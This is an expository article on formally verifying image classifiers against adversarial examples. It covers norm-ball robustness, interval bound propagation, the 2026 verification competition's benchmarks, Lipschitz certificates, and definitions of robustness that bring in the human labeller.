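# Verifying robustness to adversarial examples as people judge them

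## What an adversarial example is and what it means to verify a network

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "lorry" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A change to the picture too small for a person to notice can make these networks return a different label. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model give a wrong answer, and these tiny changes are the best-known way to make one.

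Neural network verification means trying to rule out adversarial examples by mathematical proof. Existing proofs mostly cover inputs within a small numerical distance of some given input. People want a classifier to give the right label whenever that label is clear to a person, and a network can be robust within that small distance but still fail to do this.

### Distances and norm balls

A network takes a picture as a list of numbers, $x$. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $x$ contains 3,072 numbers. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Many networks compute these scores by alternating two operations. An affine layer multiplies the numbers by a matrix of weights and adds constants. A ReLU, defined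 as $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, then replaces every negative number with zero.

To make "a small change" precise, one needs a distance between the original $x$ and the altered $x'$. Three are in common use:

$$\|x'-x\|_0 = \text{the number of positions } i \text{ where } x'_i \neq x_i$$

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

The first, L0, counts how many numbers changed, regardless of by how much. It is usually grouped with the others, though it is not strictly a norm. L2 is straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges that none of these distances perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. It uses all three mainly because most earlier work had used one of them.

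All the inputs within a distance epsilon of $x$ form a norm ball around $x$. For L-infinity this ball is a box, with one interval for each number in the input. A typical radius is epsilon = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Every other colour value in the image may also move by up to 8 steps, independently of the rest.

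The usual property to prove is local robustness:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon: \quad \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

Most verification work takes this as its specification, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). The formula requires only that the network's answer stay constant, so a network that calls a cat a lorry throughout the ball satisfies it. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) therefore puts the correct label on the right-hand side, which requires the network to be right at the centre too. This works for test images because somebody has already labelled them. Certified accuracy, the standard score in the field, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof exists at the stated radius.

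### Testing against verification

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot distinguish testing a model from verifying it. Testing means running the model under various conditions and watching for defects. Verification means producing a convincing argument that the model will not misbehave across a very broad range of conditions. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." An engineer whose tests turn up *n* failing inputs knows that at least *n* exist, but security requires some assurance that there are at most *n*.

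Testing a network for adversarial examples means attacking it. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back into the ball whenever it leaves. PGD is a good search method, but it tries only a handful of the images in the ball. If we count only whole-number colour values, the ball of radius 8/255 around a single CIFAR-10 image can contain $17^{3072}$ images, a number with 3,780 digits.

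*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what an attack can miss. The researchers attacked a small network that looked robust, running 200 steps of PGD on a handwritten eight from each of ten random starting points at epsilon 0.1. The network still labelled the worst image from the attack "eight", but an exhaustive search found another image in the same ball that the network labelled "two".

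A verifier has to account for every image in the ball. It is given a specification, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. For local robustness, the input condition is that the image lies in the ball, and the output condition is that the original label has the highest score. The verifier returns true, false with a counterexample, or unknown if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide.

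*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and as complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the property holds. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Achieving both can take a lot of computation, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, and in practice its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers scale poorly, while incomplete ones lose so much precision on deep networks that they often fail to prove properties that hold.

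A verifier that is sound in theory can also be wrong about the deployed network. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations matters. For example, in double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can come out as 0 and $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ as 1. They built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

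Verifiers, like other software, also have bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample on the main track for eight of the thirteen competing tools, although a wrong answer lost a tool 150 points and a right one earned only 10. So "proved" means that a program one has reason to trust has proved the property for the idealised network.

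### Interval bound propagation, worked by hand

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation (IBP). It passes a whole box of images through the network at once, keeping a lower and an upper limit for every number at each layer.

For an affine layer with weight matrix $W$ and constants $b$, Gowal and colleagues describe the box by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$ (half its width in each direction). The new centre is $W\mu + b$ and the new radius is $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with all minus signs removed, because a negative weight flips an interval without narrowing it. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the ends of the new interval. The last step is to compute the lowest possible value of the margin, which is the score of the original label minus the score of a rival. If that value is positive for every rival, every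 image in the box keeps the original label.

Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two labels, A and B. Its margin is

$$m = \text{ReLU}(2a - b) - \text{ReLU}(b - a)$$

and it answers A when $m$ is positive and B when $m$ is negative. At the point (0.6, 0.2) the first bracket is 1.0 and the second is −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0. The margin is 1.0 and the label is A.

If both inputs can move by up to 0.1, the first bracket has centre 1.0 and radius 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies in [0.7, 1.3]. The second has centre −0.4 and radius 0.2, so it lies in [−0.6, −0.2], and its ReLU is always 0. The margin therefore lies in [0.7, 1.3]. Since the margin is always positive, this proves that the label is A at all of the infinitely many points in the square, without testing any of them.

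At epsilon 0.3 the first bracket lies in [0.1, 1.9] and the second in [−1.0, 0.2]. After the ReLUs the margin lies somewhere in [−0.1, 1.9]. That interval includes negative numbers, so the proof fails. The failure alone does not establish that the label changes, because IBP can overestimate the range. In this case the label does change: at the corner (0.3, 0.5) the margin is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, the network answers B, and the verifier has its counterexample. (The break-even radius is 0.28.)

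A network with margin $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(a) + 0.1$ shows how IBP overestimates the range. The margin is always 0.1, but IBP bounds the two ReLUs separately and ignores the fact that they are always equal. With $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6, it gives the range [−0.1, 0.3], so it cannot prove that the margin is positive. If we split the interval for $a$ into four pieces of width 0.05, IBP gives [0.05, 0.15] on each piece, which proves that the margin is positive over the whole interval. This is the idea of branch and bound, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that state-of-the-art complete verifiers explicitly adopt it. However, the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

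IBP limits are usually far too wide to be useful on an ordinary network of any depth. Gowal and colleagues put these limits into training, so that the network adapts until they become tight. A pass of IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which made this practical. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they reached a verified error of 67.96%, or a certified accuracy of about 32%. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best certified training methods still rely on IBP. The strongest CIFAR-10 network at that radius in the 2026 competition has a certified accuracy of 35.49%, only about 3.5 percentage points higher after eight years of work.

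### Which inputs should a proof cover?

In the two-input example, the point (0.3, 0.5) is a counterexample to local robustness at epsilon 0.3. Whether the network is wrong there depends on the point's correct label, which the formula does not specify. If the correct label is B, the network was right to change its answer, and a network that passed the check would misclassify the point.

The missing piece is a labelling oracle, an idealised function that gives each input the label people would give it, or "no label" if they would give none. Nobody has a formula for this function, only samples of it, which are images that people have already labelled.

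Goodfellow and Papernot argued that verification has to begin by defining the set of legal inputs, meaning the inputs that the model ought to classify correctly. Ordinary software raises the same issue, since many compilers have undefined behaviour on some inputs and nobody expects a guarantee for those. For a classifier, the legal set is often much larger than a benchmark's test set. They found that, judged against the legal set, the verification systems of their day had two limits, both of which still apply to local robustness.

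One is that nobody can list all the centre points. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of a particular $x$, and no one can anticipate every natural image that a camera will take. Certificates for 10,000 test images cover 10,000 small boxes, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie in none of them. An operator could run the verifier on the new photograph, but nobody has labelled it, so the certificate would show that the network's answer is constant in that neighbourhood, not that it is correct. Eight years later *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* describes the designer's ideal as understanding robustness in all "relevant" balls (the quotation marks are in the original).

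Requiring a constant label around every possible input, rather than only around the centres, doesn't help either. Any picture of a cat is connected to any picture of a dog by a chain of images, each within epsilon of the next. If no step may change the label, the cat and the dog get the same label. Someone therefore has to specify which inputs the requirement covers.

The other limit is that the neighbourhoods are, as Goodfellow and Papernot put it, "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". Researchers use small norm balls because, if the ball is small enough, people agree that everything inside it belongs to the same class. The true region of constant class is presumably larger, less regular and harder to write down. For example, brightening a whole photograph by 9 steps out of 255 takes it outside the 8/255 ball, though hardly anyone would relabel it. Goodfellow and Papernot offer no measurements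 for the claim that people agree inside small balls. The claim is plausible for a tiny epsilon and must fail for a large one. A proof about the network can't show where it begins to fail, because that depends on how people judge the images.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues described the same problem a year earlier in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). The main difficulty, they wrote, is that image classification tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense"; ideally, the classifier should assign the same labels as a human. Some networks do have a full specification. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), Bollig gives the example of a small ReLU network that is supposed to return the larger of two numbers, a requirement that can be written exactly in one line of logic. No such line exists for "this is a picture of a dog", and Bollig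 adds that if we could write one, we probably would not need the network.

Huang and colleagues avoided the obstacle by assuming that each image is surrounded by a region whose points a human cannot tell apart, so that all of them have the same true class. The user specifies the region, for simplicity as a diameter under some chosen norm, and the verifier searches it for a change of label. Human judgement enters only once, before the proof begins, and the verifier cannot check it. If people would label some image in the region differently, the proof can still succeed and certify a wrong answer.

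## What verifiers are asked to prove in 2026

In 2016, Huang and colleagues left the user to choose the region around each image. The 2026 verification competition is a good record of what users now choose. Research groups and companies proposed its 30 benchmarks, which contain 3,618 instances, each with one network, one specification and one time limit.

### Thirty benchmarks sorted by what they cover

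For 23 of the benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' own descriptions. Sorting these by the kind of input set, and adding up the published number of instances for each benchmark, gives these counts:

| Input set | Benchmarks | Instances | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball or box around a data point | 10 | 1,106 | test photographs, engine sensor readings |
| Range of physical states | 3 | 278 | aircraft that might collide |
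| Output of a generator | 3 | 153 | generated camera images of a road |
| Semantic transformation | 1 | 100 | small camera movements |
| Text embedding (a sentence turned into numbers) | 1 | 1,080 | rewordings of a question to a chatbot |
| Artificial problems | 3 | 192 | logic formulas encoded as networks |
| Mixed or other | 2 | 314 | database lookups |
| No description yet | 7 | 395 | malware classification |

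A few of these placements are judgement calls. The engine-sensor benchmark includes some properties with fixed input ranges that are not centred on any reading. One of the generators learned to shear handwritten digits, so its benchmark could also count as a semantic transformation. Benchmark counts are a better guide than instance counts, because proposers decide how many instances to submit, and one set of sentences accounts for 30% of the total.

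Twelve of the described benchmarks concern images, not counting one that reuses older problems. Eight of them cover a neighbourhood of a test image, three cover the output of a generator, and one covers camera movement. Most of the other input sets are also boxes by the time they reach the verifier, meaning that each number has a lower and an upper limit. The camera benchmark sets these limits for every pixel, and the sentence benchmark sets them for each of the 30 numbers that encode a sentence. The boxes differ in what the numbers mean and how the limits were chosen.

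When a network's inputs are physical states, an engineer can often choose on principle which states to verify. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers describing the aircraft and advise it how to turn to avoid a collision. Three tools now settle all 186 properties of these networks within 116 seconds per property. A control benchmark called cersyve goes further and covers every state within fixed bounds, which is feasible because its systems have only two to six dimensions. Its proposers point out that most benchmarks cover either part of the state space or a small neighbourhood of some data samples.

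For photographs, nobody can write down such a range, so proposers instead use neighbourhoods of labelled images. None of the 23 descriptions mentions asking people whether the inputs in a set keep their label.

### Large networks or large changes

The vision transformer benchmark shows roughly what verifiers can handle. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and mixes information between them using an operation called attention, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The proposers therefore made their two networks very small, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). These networks label only 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Epsilon is 1/255, so each colour value may change by at most one step.

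Even so, α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of the competition, proved only 123 of the 200 instances within the 100-second limit for each. The tool ACT reported proving all 200, but this is weak evidence that its proofs are sound. The proposers had removed nearly all the images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. On other benchmarks, ACT had ten wrong results or missing counterexamples.

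The proposers had also removed images that a simple method could easily verify. Such filtering is common in the competition, so the share of instances a tool proves is not an estimate of how often a network is robust.

VGG16, a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 138 million parameters, nearly 2,000 times as many as the transformers. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, which had an average time limit of 20 minutes. Some of these instances allow a change to only one pixel, chosen at random. Others allow changes to all 150,528 numbers in the image, but the description gives no radius for any of them. The 18 proofs show that a verifier can process a network of this size, but they are little evidence that the network is robust to changes that matter to people.

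Larger radii tend to produce counterexamples. The traffic-sign benchmark uses L-infinity radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the 0 to 255 colour scale. Most of the weights in its networks are restricted to +1 and −1. No tool proved any of its 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 and left the other nine unresolved.

Certified training helps, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The strongest CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 gets only 57.19% of unaltered images right and has a certified accuracy of 35.49%. A network of the same design trained for 2/255 gets 83.54% right and has a certified accuracy of 66.04%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and slightly larger pictures, accuracy at 1/255 is 41.21% on unaltered images and 27.81% certified. Verification is also becoming a bottleneck for such networks. With 1,000 seconds for each test image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of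 60,000 cases undecided across six networks.

### What the new specification language adds

Competitors write specifications in a shared format called VNN-LIB. A file describes what a counterexample would look like, and a tool proves the property by showing that no such input exists. For local robustness on a CIFAR-10 image, the file contains 6,144 limits, a lower and an upper limit for each of the image's 3,072 pixel values. It also contains the condition that one of the nine other labels scores higher than the correct one.

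Version 1.0 of the format assumed a single network with one input and one output. This made it awkward to state properties that compare two runs of the same network, for example monotonicity, which requires that a larger input produce a larger output. People worked around this by merging several networks into one before verification, so the verifier checked a different file from the ones in use. One power-grid benchmark has sines and cosines built into its network because the format could not express them.

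*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal grammar and a precise meaning. A file can now declare several networks, or several copies of one, and state conditions that relate them. It can refer to hidden layers as well as inputs and outputs. It also specifies the number type, such as 32-bit floating point, so a user can ask for a proof about the arithmetic the deployed network performs. Four of the competition's benchmarks exist only in the new format. In one, on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

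The changes for nonlinear conditions are less clear. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the improvements, while Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic operations are the same as in version 1.0. Their grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or exponential. These operations are enough to express an L2 ball as a limit on a sum of squares.

None of these additions concerns perception. The grammar builds every condition out of individual numbers in a network's inputs, outputs and hidden layers, and has no term for "the same object" or "a label that people would agree on". Someone could declare a second network that predicts human judgement and require the classifier to agree with it, but they would first have to build that network and show that it predicts well.

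### Certificates from the way a network is built

The tools in the competition analyse a network after somebody has trained it. Another approach is to design the network so that each answer comes with a certificate. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this yields a safe radius. If the highest score is $F_1$ and the second highest is $F_2$, then no change with L2 length up to

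$$r = \frac{F_1 - F_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the label. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the same change can lower one score and raise the other. With $L = 1$ and scores of 3.1 and 2.4, the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.5. Finding it takes a single run of the network.

The formula is useful only if $L$ is known and small. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but for an ordinary network this product is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore use layers whose constant is 1, usually orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

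Keeping matrices orthogonal throughout training used to take a lot of computation, and most of these networks stayed small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update each matrix by multiplying it by another that is very nearly orthogonal. This second matrix takes little computation to find because each training step is small. They correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replace convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels, with plain shifts. They justify this by proving that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign.

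This allowed them to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Their best results include the following, where the CIFAR-10 network also trained on artificially generated images:

| Images | Parameters | L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
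| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% on ImageNet at radius 1. Certificates of this kind now exist for networks more than ten times the size of VGG16, though not for every architecture. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

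The guarantee still covers a norm ball, and the balls are small by human standards. VGG16 accepts images made up of 150,528 numbers. In an image of that size, a change of L2 length 1, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about two thirds of a step out of 255. The harmless brightening by 9 steps mentioned earlier has an L2 length of 13.7.

These percentages are also not directly comparable with the L-infinity results from the competition. For CIFAR-10, the largest L-infinity box that fits inside an L2 ball of radius 36/255 has a radius of only 0.65/255, so certified accuracies of 81.7% in one norm and 35.49% in the other measure robustness to very different sets of perturbations.

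### Why norm balls persist

The formula for local robustness doesn't require a norm, and Brau and colleagues write it for any distance between inputs. Norms are convenient because existing proof methods depend on them. Interval bounds start from a box, and the Lipschitz certificate above uses L2 length. Anyone who replaces the norm with a more realistic distance must either find a new way to bound the network's output or translate the new input set back into a box.

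Specifying a norm ball also requires no knowledge of the subject. Given a labelled test set and a value of epsilon, a short script can write any number of specifications for any kind of data. Other input sets take more work. The camera benchmark relies on dense three-dimensional scans of rooms, and the power-grid benchmark needed patterns of electricity demand known to have a workable solution.

Another advantage is that scores are comparable. Hu and colleagues can list their CIFAR-10 networks beside eight earlier designs at the same three radii, and a reader can see which is ahead. Readers couldn't rank the designs this way if every group verified its networks on the input set that best suited its own application. Researchers who are rewarded for improving a common score have good reason to keep it, even if most of them accept that it measures the wrong thing.

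Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that norms make attacks easy to construct and match our ideas about what people can perceive. They call the size of a norm ball "a reliable proxy" for how detectable an adversarial example is, but make an exception for geometric changes such as rotation, where the distance may not reflect how hard the change is to detect. The proxy is reasonable for faint noise but poor for rotating or shifting a picture, which changes nearly every pixel and leaves the content the same.

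### Whether a certificate provides security

Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Researchers often describe a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That assumes the original answer was right, but in a deployed system the image may already come from an attacker. An adversarial example can itself be certified, and the certificate then guarantees that nearby images get the same wrong answer.

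They have several further objections. Attackers can use certificates to learn where not to look, so publishing them can make attacks more efficient. An attacker can choose a different norm, or rotate the picture, and needs to succeed only once. Many certified radii are so small that imperceptible changes lie outside them. A radius of 2 also means little to a user who doesn't know whether other clean images lie within that distance. The worst outcome, in their view, would be "security theater", where an operator sees the word "guaranteed" and neglects other protection. This is plausible, but they haven't measured what operators believe, and they call for studies of it.

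Cullen and colleagues also answer two objections to their position. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but think the false confidence could outweigh the benefit. The second is that researchers write for specialists and are not responsible for what others make of their results. Cullen and colleagues reply that specialists also need to know the limits, and that non-specialists will increasingly rely on these systems. Brau and colleagues are much more optimistic about certification, but they accept the technical point and write that no current approach comes close to certifying correctness on new inputs.

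Certified accuracy provides a guarantee about many images together, even though the argument about images already under attack is right for any single image. Suppose the photographs sent to a system resemble its test set, and an attacker can change each one by at most epsilon before it arrives. Every photograph that the network would have labelled correctly, with a certificate at that radius, keeps its correct label whatever the attacker does. The share of correct answers under attack is therefore at least the certified accuracy, apart from sampling error. For the strongest CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, at least about 35% of answers remain correct, although the operator can't tell which ones. The guarantee doesn't require labels for the new photographs, but it holds only if the attacker stays inside the epsilon ball and people would give every image in the ball the same label as the original.

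## Definitions that include the human judge, and their limits

Local robustness relies on the user to choose a ball small enough that the human label stays constant inside it. Several groups have instead tried to represent the human judge in the formula as a mathematical function.

### The full property

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the labelling oracle as a function $\mathcal{O}$ and use a "garbage class", $\bot$, for "no label". For a digit classifier, $\bot$ covers static, photographs of dogs and scribbles that nobody could read as a digit. The legal inputs are the rest, and a classifier $f$ does what people want if

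$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \mathcal{O}(x) \neq \bot: \quad f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x)$$

This formula contains no distance, epsilon or starting image. It covers photographs nobody has taken yet and images an attacker builds from scratch. Tramèr and colleagues point out that people could label many inputs that would never appear in a dataset, partly because researchers clean and standardise the data first.

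They also concede that a definition based on the oracle "has proven difficult to work with", because finding out the value of $\mathcal{O}$ means asking people. Researchers therefore fell back on small changes to an image whose label they already know. Suppose the classifier is right about $x$, and $x^*$ lies within epsilon of it. There are two opposite ways to go wrong at $x^*$:

$$\text{sensitivity:} \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x) \ \text{ although } \ \mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$$

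$$\text{invariance:} \quad f(x^*) = f(x) \ \text{ although } \ \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x) \text{ and } \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot$$

Tramèr and colleagues follow the field's usual definition of a sensitivity adversarial example, which requires only that the model's label change inside the ball. They state the condition $\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$ as the assumption behind this definition, not as part of it. The definition of an invariance adversarial example needs the distance limit for a different reason. Without it, any ordinary 3 that a network misreads as an 8 would count as an invariance adversarial example for every 8 that the network reads correctly.

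A proof of local robustness rules out sensitivity adversarial examples in the ball. It does the reverse for invariance: if the human label changes to another label anywhere in the ball, the proof guarantees that the network is wrong there. What matters is therefore the smallest change that gives an input a different label,

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{ \|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\} \}$$

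A certificate with a radius below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ covers no image of another class, and a certificate with a radius above it proves an error.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose each input is a pair $(u, v)$. People ignore $u$ and answer A if $v$ is at most 0.3 and B if it is larger. For example, $u$ could be the lighting in a photograph and $v$ the shape of the object. The classifier correctly answers A at $(0, 0)$, and we ask for an L-infinity certificate there.

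At radius 0.3, the ball is a square in which every point has the human label A, so the certificate is correct throughout. However, the square extends only to $u = 0.3$, so it excludes the point $(1, 0)$, which also has the human label A. A classifier that outputs A for $u$ below 0.5 and B otherwise passes the check but mislabels $(1, 0)$.

At radius 0.5, the square contains $(0, 0.4)$, which people label B. A certificate proves that the classifier outputs A everywhere in the square, and therefore that it is wrong at $(0, 0.4)$. A perfect classifier would fail this check, and the verifier would report $(0, 0.4)$ as its counterexample.

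No radius avoids both problems. The radius must be at least 1 to reach $(1, 0)$, and a ball that large includes many points labelled B. Using one epsilon for a whole dataset makes this worse, because $\varepsilon^*$ is 5.3 at $(0, -5)$ but only 0.01 at $(0, 0.29)$.

Tramèr and colleagues show the same thing with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. A change of L2 length 19 can replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier's label should change for the pineapple but not for the noise, yet any L2 ball around the original photograph contains both altered images or neither. The ImageNet certificates of Hu and colleagues stop at radius 1, so this example is not evidence that they are wrong.

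### Why test scores can hide the problem

One might expect a network that ignores real differences between classes to do badly on ordinary tests. Tramèr and colleagues construct a simple task in which it does well. Each object has a hidden class $z$, either +1 or −1. The feature $x_1$ equals $z/2$, and people label the object by the sign of $x_1$. Another feature, $x_2$, is always +1 or −1 and has almost nothing to do with the class: it matches $z$ perhaps 50.5% of the time. (There are further, noisy features, which don't matter here.)

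Suppose someone now collects a dataset and removes the unusual cases, leaving examples in which $x_2$ matches the class, say, 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ has a certified accuracy of 99% at an L-infinity radius of 0.99, because no change smaller than 1 can flip that sign. But changing $x_1$ by slightly more than 0.5 flips the human label, so an attacker can make this classifier disagree with people on every input while staying within the certified radius.

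They suggest that real datasets contain such features. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it is still a clue after each pixel changes by 0.4. Yet hardly anyone would define an 8 by its number of bright pixels.

### A distance that agrees with people

Since the trouble comes from the norm, an obvious remedy is a better distance. Tramèr and colleagues define a distance as aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input that doesn't:

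$$\text{if } \mathcal{O}(x_1) = \mathcal{O}(x) \text{ and } \mathcal{O}(x_2) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \text{ then } \text{dist}(x, x_1) < \text{dist}(x, x_2)$$

In the two-number example, L-infinity distance is misaligned because $(0, 0)$ is closer to $(0, 0.4)$, which has a different label, than to $(1, 0)$, which has the same label. The distances are 0.4 and 1.

Their Lemma 4 is that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The proof is short. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Collect one example $\alpha_c$ of each label $c$, which for CIFAR-10 means ten pictures. To classify a new legal input $x$, measure its distance to each example and return the label of the nearest. If the correct label is $y$, then $\alpha_y$ shares a label with $x$ and the other examples do not, so alignment gives

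$$\text{dist}(x, \alpha_y) < \text{dist}(x, \alpha_c) \quad \text{for every } c \neq y$$

The nearest example is therefore $\alpha_y$, so this nearest-neighbour classifier is correct on every legal input when the distance is aligned.

Conversely, a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, including on which inputs have no label, gives us an aligned distance. The distance between two inputs is 0 if the classifier gives them the same answer and 1 if it doesn't. So anyone who can build either an aligned distance or such a classifier can build the other with almost no further work.

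Alignment is a very strong requirement, though. Measuring only the gap in $v$, without the irrelevant number $u$, does not achieve it, because $(0, 0.29)$ is then 0.29 away from $(0, 0)$, which has the same label, but 0.02 away from $(0, 0.31)$, which has a different one. More generally, no distance that varies continuously with the input can be aligned where two labels meet directly. Two inputs just either side of the border are almost no distance apart, and alignment would require every member of each class to be even closer to the input on its own side. At the border, both classes would then be at distance zero, so the distance could not separate them. A measure of similarity can therefore be much better than L2 and still fail this definition.

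### Partial and complete specifications

A verifier needs only a set of inputs on which the human label is constant, and the name of that label, not an aligned distance. In the two-number example, the box with $u$ between −10 and 10 and $v$ between −0.3 and 0.3 is a correct specification for A. It includes $(1, 0)$ and leaves out $(0, 0.4)$. Whoever writes it has to know that $u$ doesn't affect the label and that the label stays A for $v$ in this range, but doesn't need to know where the label A ends. A smaller box that stopped at $v = 0.2$ would also be correct.

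Lemma 4 does not rule out partial specifications. For example, if we know that small rotations never turn one traffic sign into another, we can specify that without being able to recognise traffic signs.

A complete specification would consist of one set for each label. Together the sets would contain every legal input, and no set would contain a legal input that belongs to another label. Anyone able to check which set an input is in could then classify every legal input correctly, so writing the specification is at least as hard as the original task. A partial specification that covers 60% of the legal inputs yields a classifier that is correct on those and gives no label for the rest, and the work of writing it presumably grows with the share it covers. Norm balls around a test set cover a very small share, because almost no new photograph lies inside one.

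Bollig remarks that if we could define "dog", we would probably not need the network. This remark therefore applies only to complete specifications. Even with a complete specification, we might still need the network, because a reference classifier could be useful in a proof but too slow or expensive to deploy.

### Measuring risk against a human labeller

Another way to include the judge is to change the score and leave the ball as it is. The usual adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which some change within epsilon makes the classifier disagree with the original label. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, object that the correct label may itself change within that distance. They introduce a base classifier $g$, which for vision tasks is the human visual system. A change $\delta$ of size at most epsilon counts as adversarial only if

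$$f(x) = g(x), \qquad g(x + \delta) = g(x), \qquad f(x + \delta) \neq g(x)$$

Under this definition, a changed input is an adversarial example if the classifier was right before the change, people see no change of class, and the classifier's answer changes. If the classifier was already wrong, its mistake counts as an ordinary error.

Their main result is that robustness need not reduce accuracy if the human judge is Bayes-optimal, meaning that the judge always chooses the most probable label for an input. In that case, every classifier that minimises the ordinary risk plus any multiple of the new adversarial risk is also Bayes-optimal, so no classifier makes fewer errors on average. With the usual definition of adversarial risk, this holds only under a margin condition, which requires that practically no input lie within epsilon of one with a different best label. If the condition fails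 and training puts enough weight on robustness, the resulting classifier is less accurate.

Suggala and colleagues illustrate the condition with points from two squares, each a distance of 1 from the boundary between the classes. The labels are random enough that even the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time. With 100,000 training points and the usual definition, the error stayed at 30% for every epsilon up to 1. For larger epsilons, the error could rise because training penalized the classifier for changing its answer where it should.

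The theorem assumes unlimited data and places no restriction on the form of the classifier, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy lost in certified training is due to the definition. Nearly optimal accuracy also doesn't guarantee robustness. In another of their constructions, a classifier's error is within two percentage points of the best possible, yet small changes that don't affect the correct label can fool it on at least 95% of inputs.

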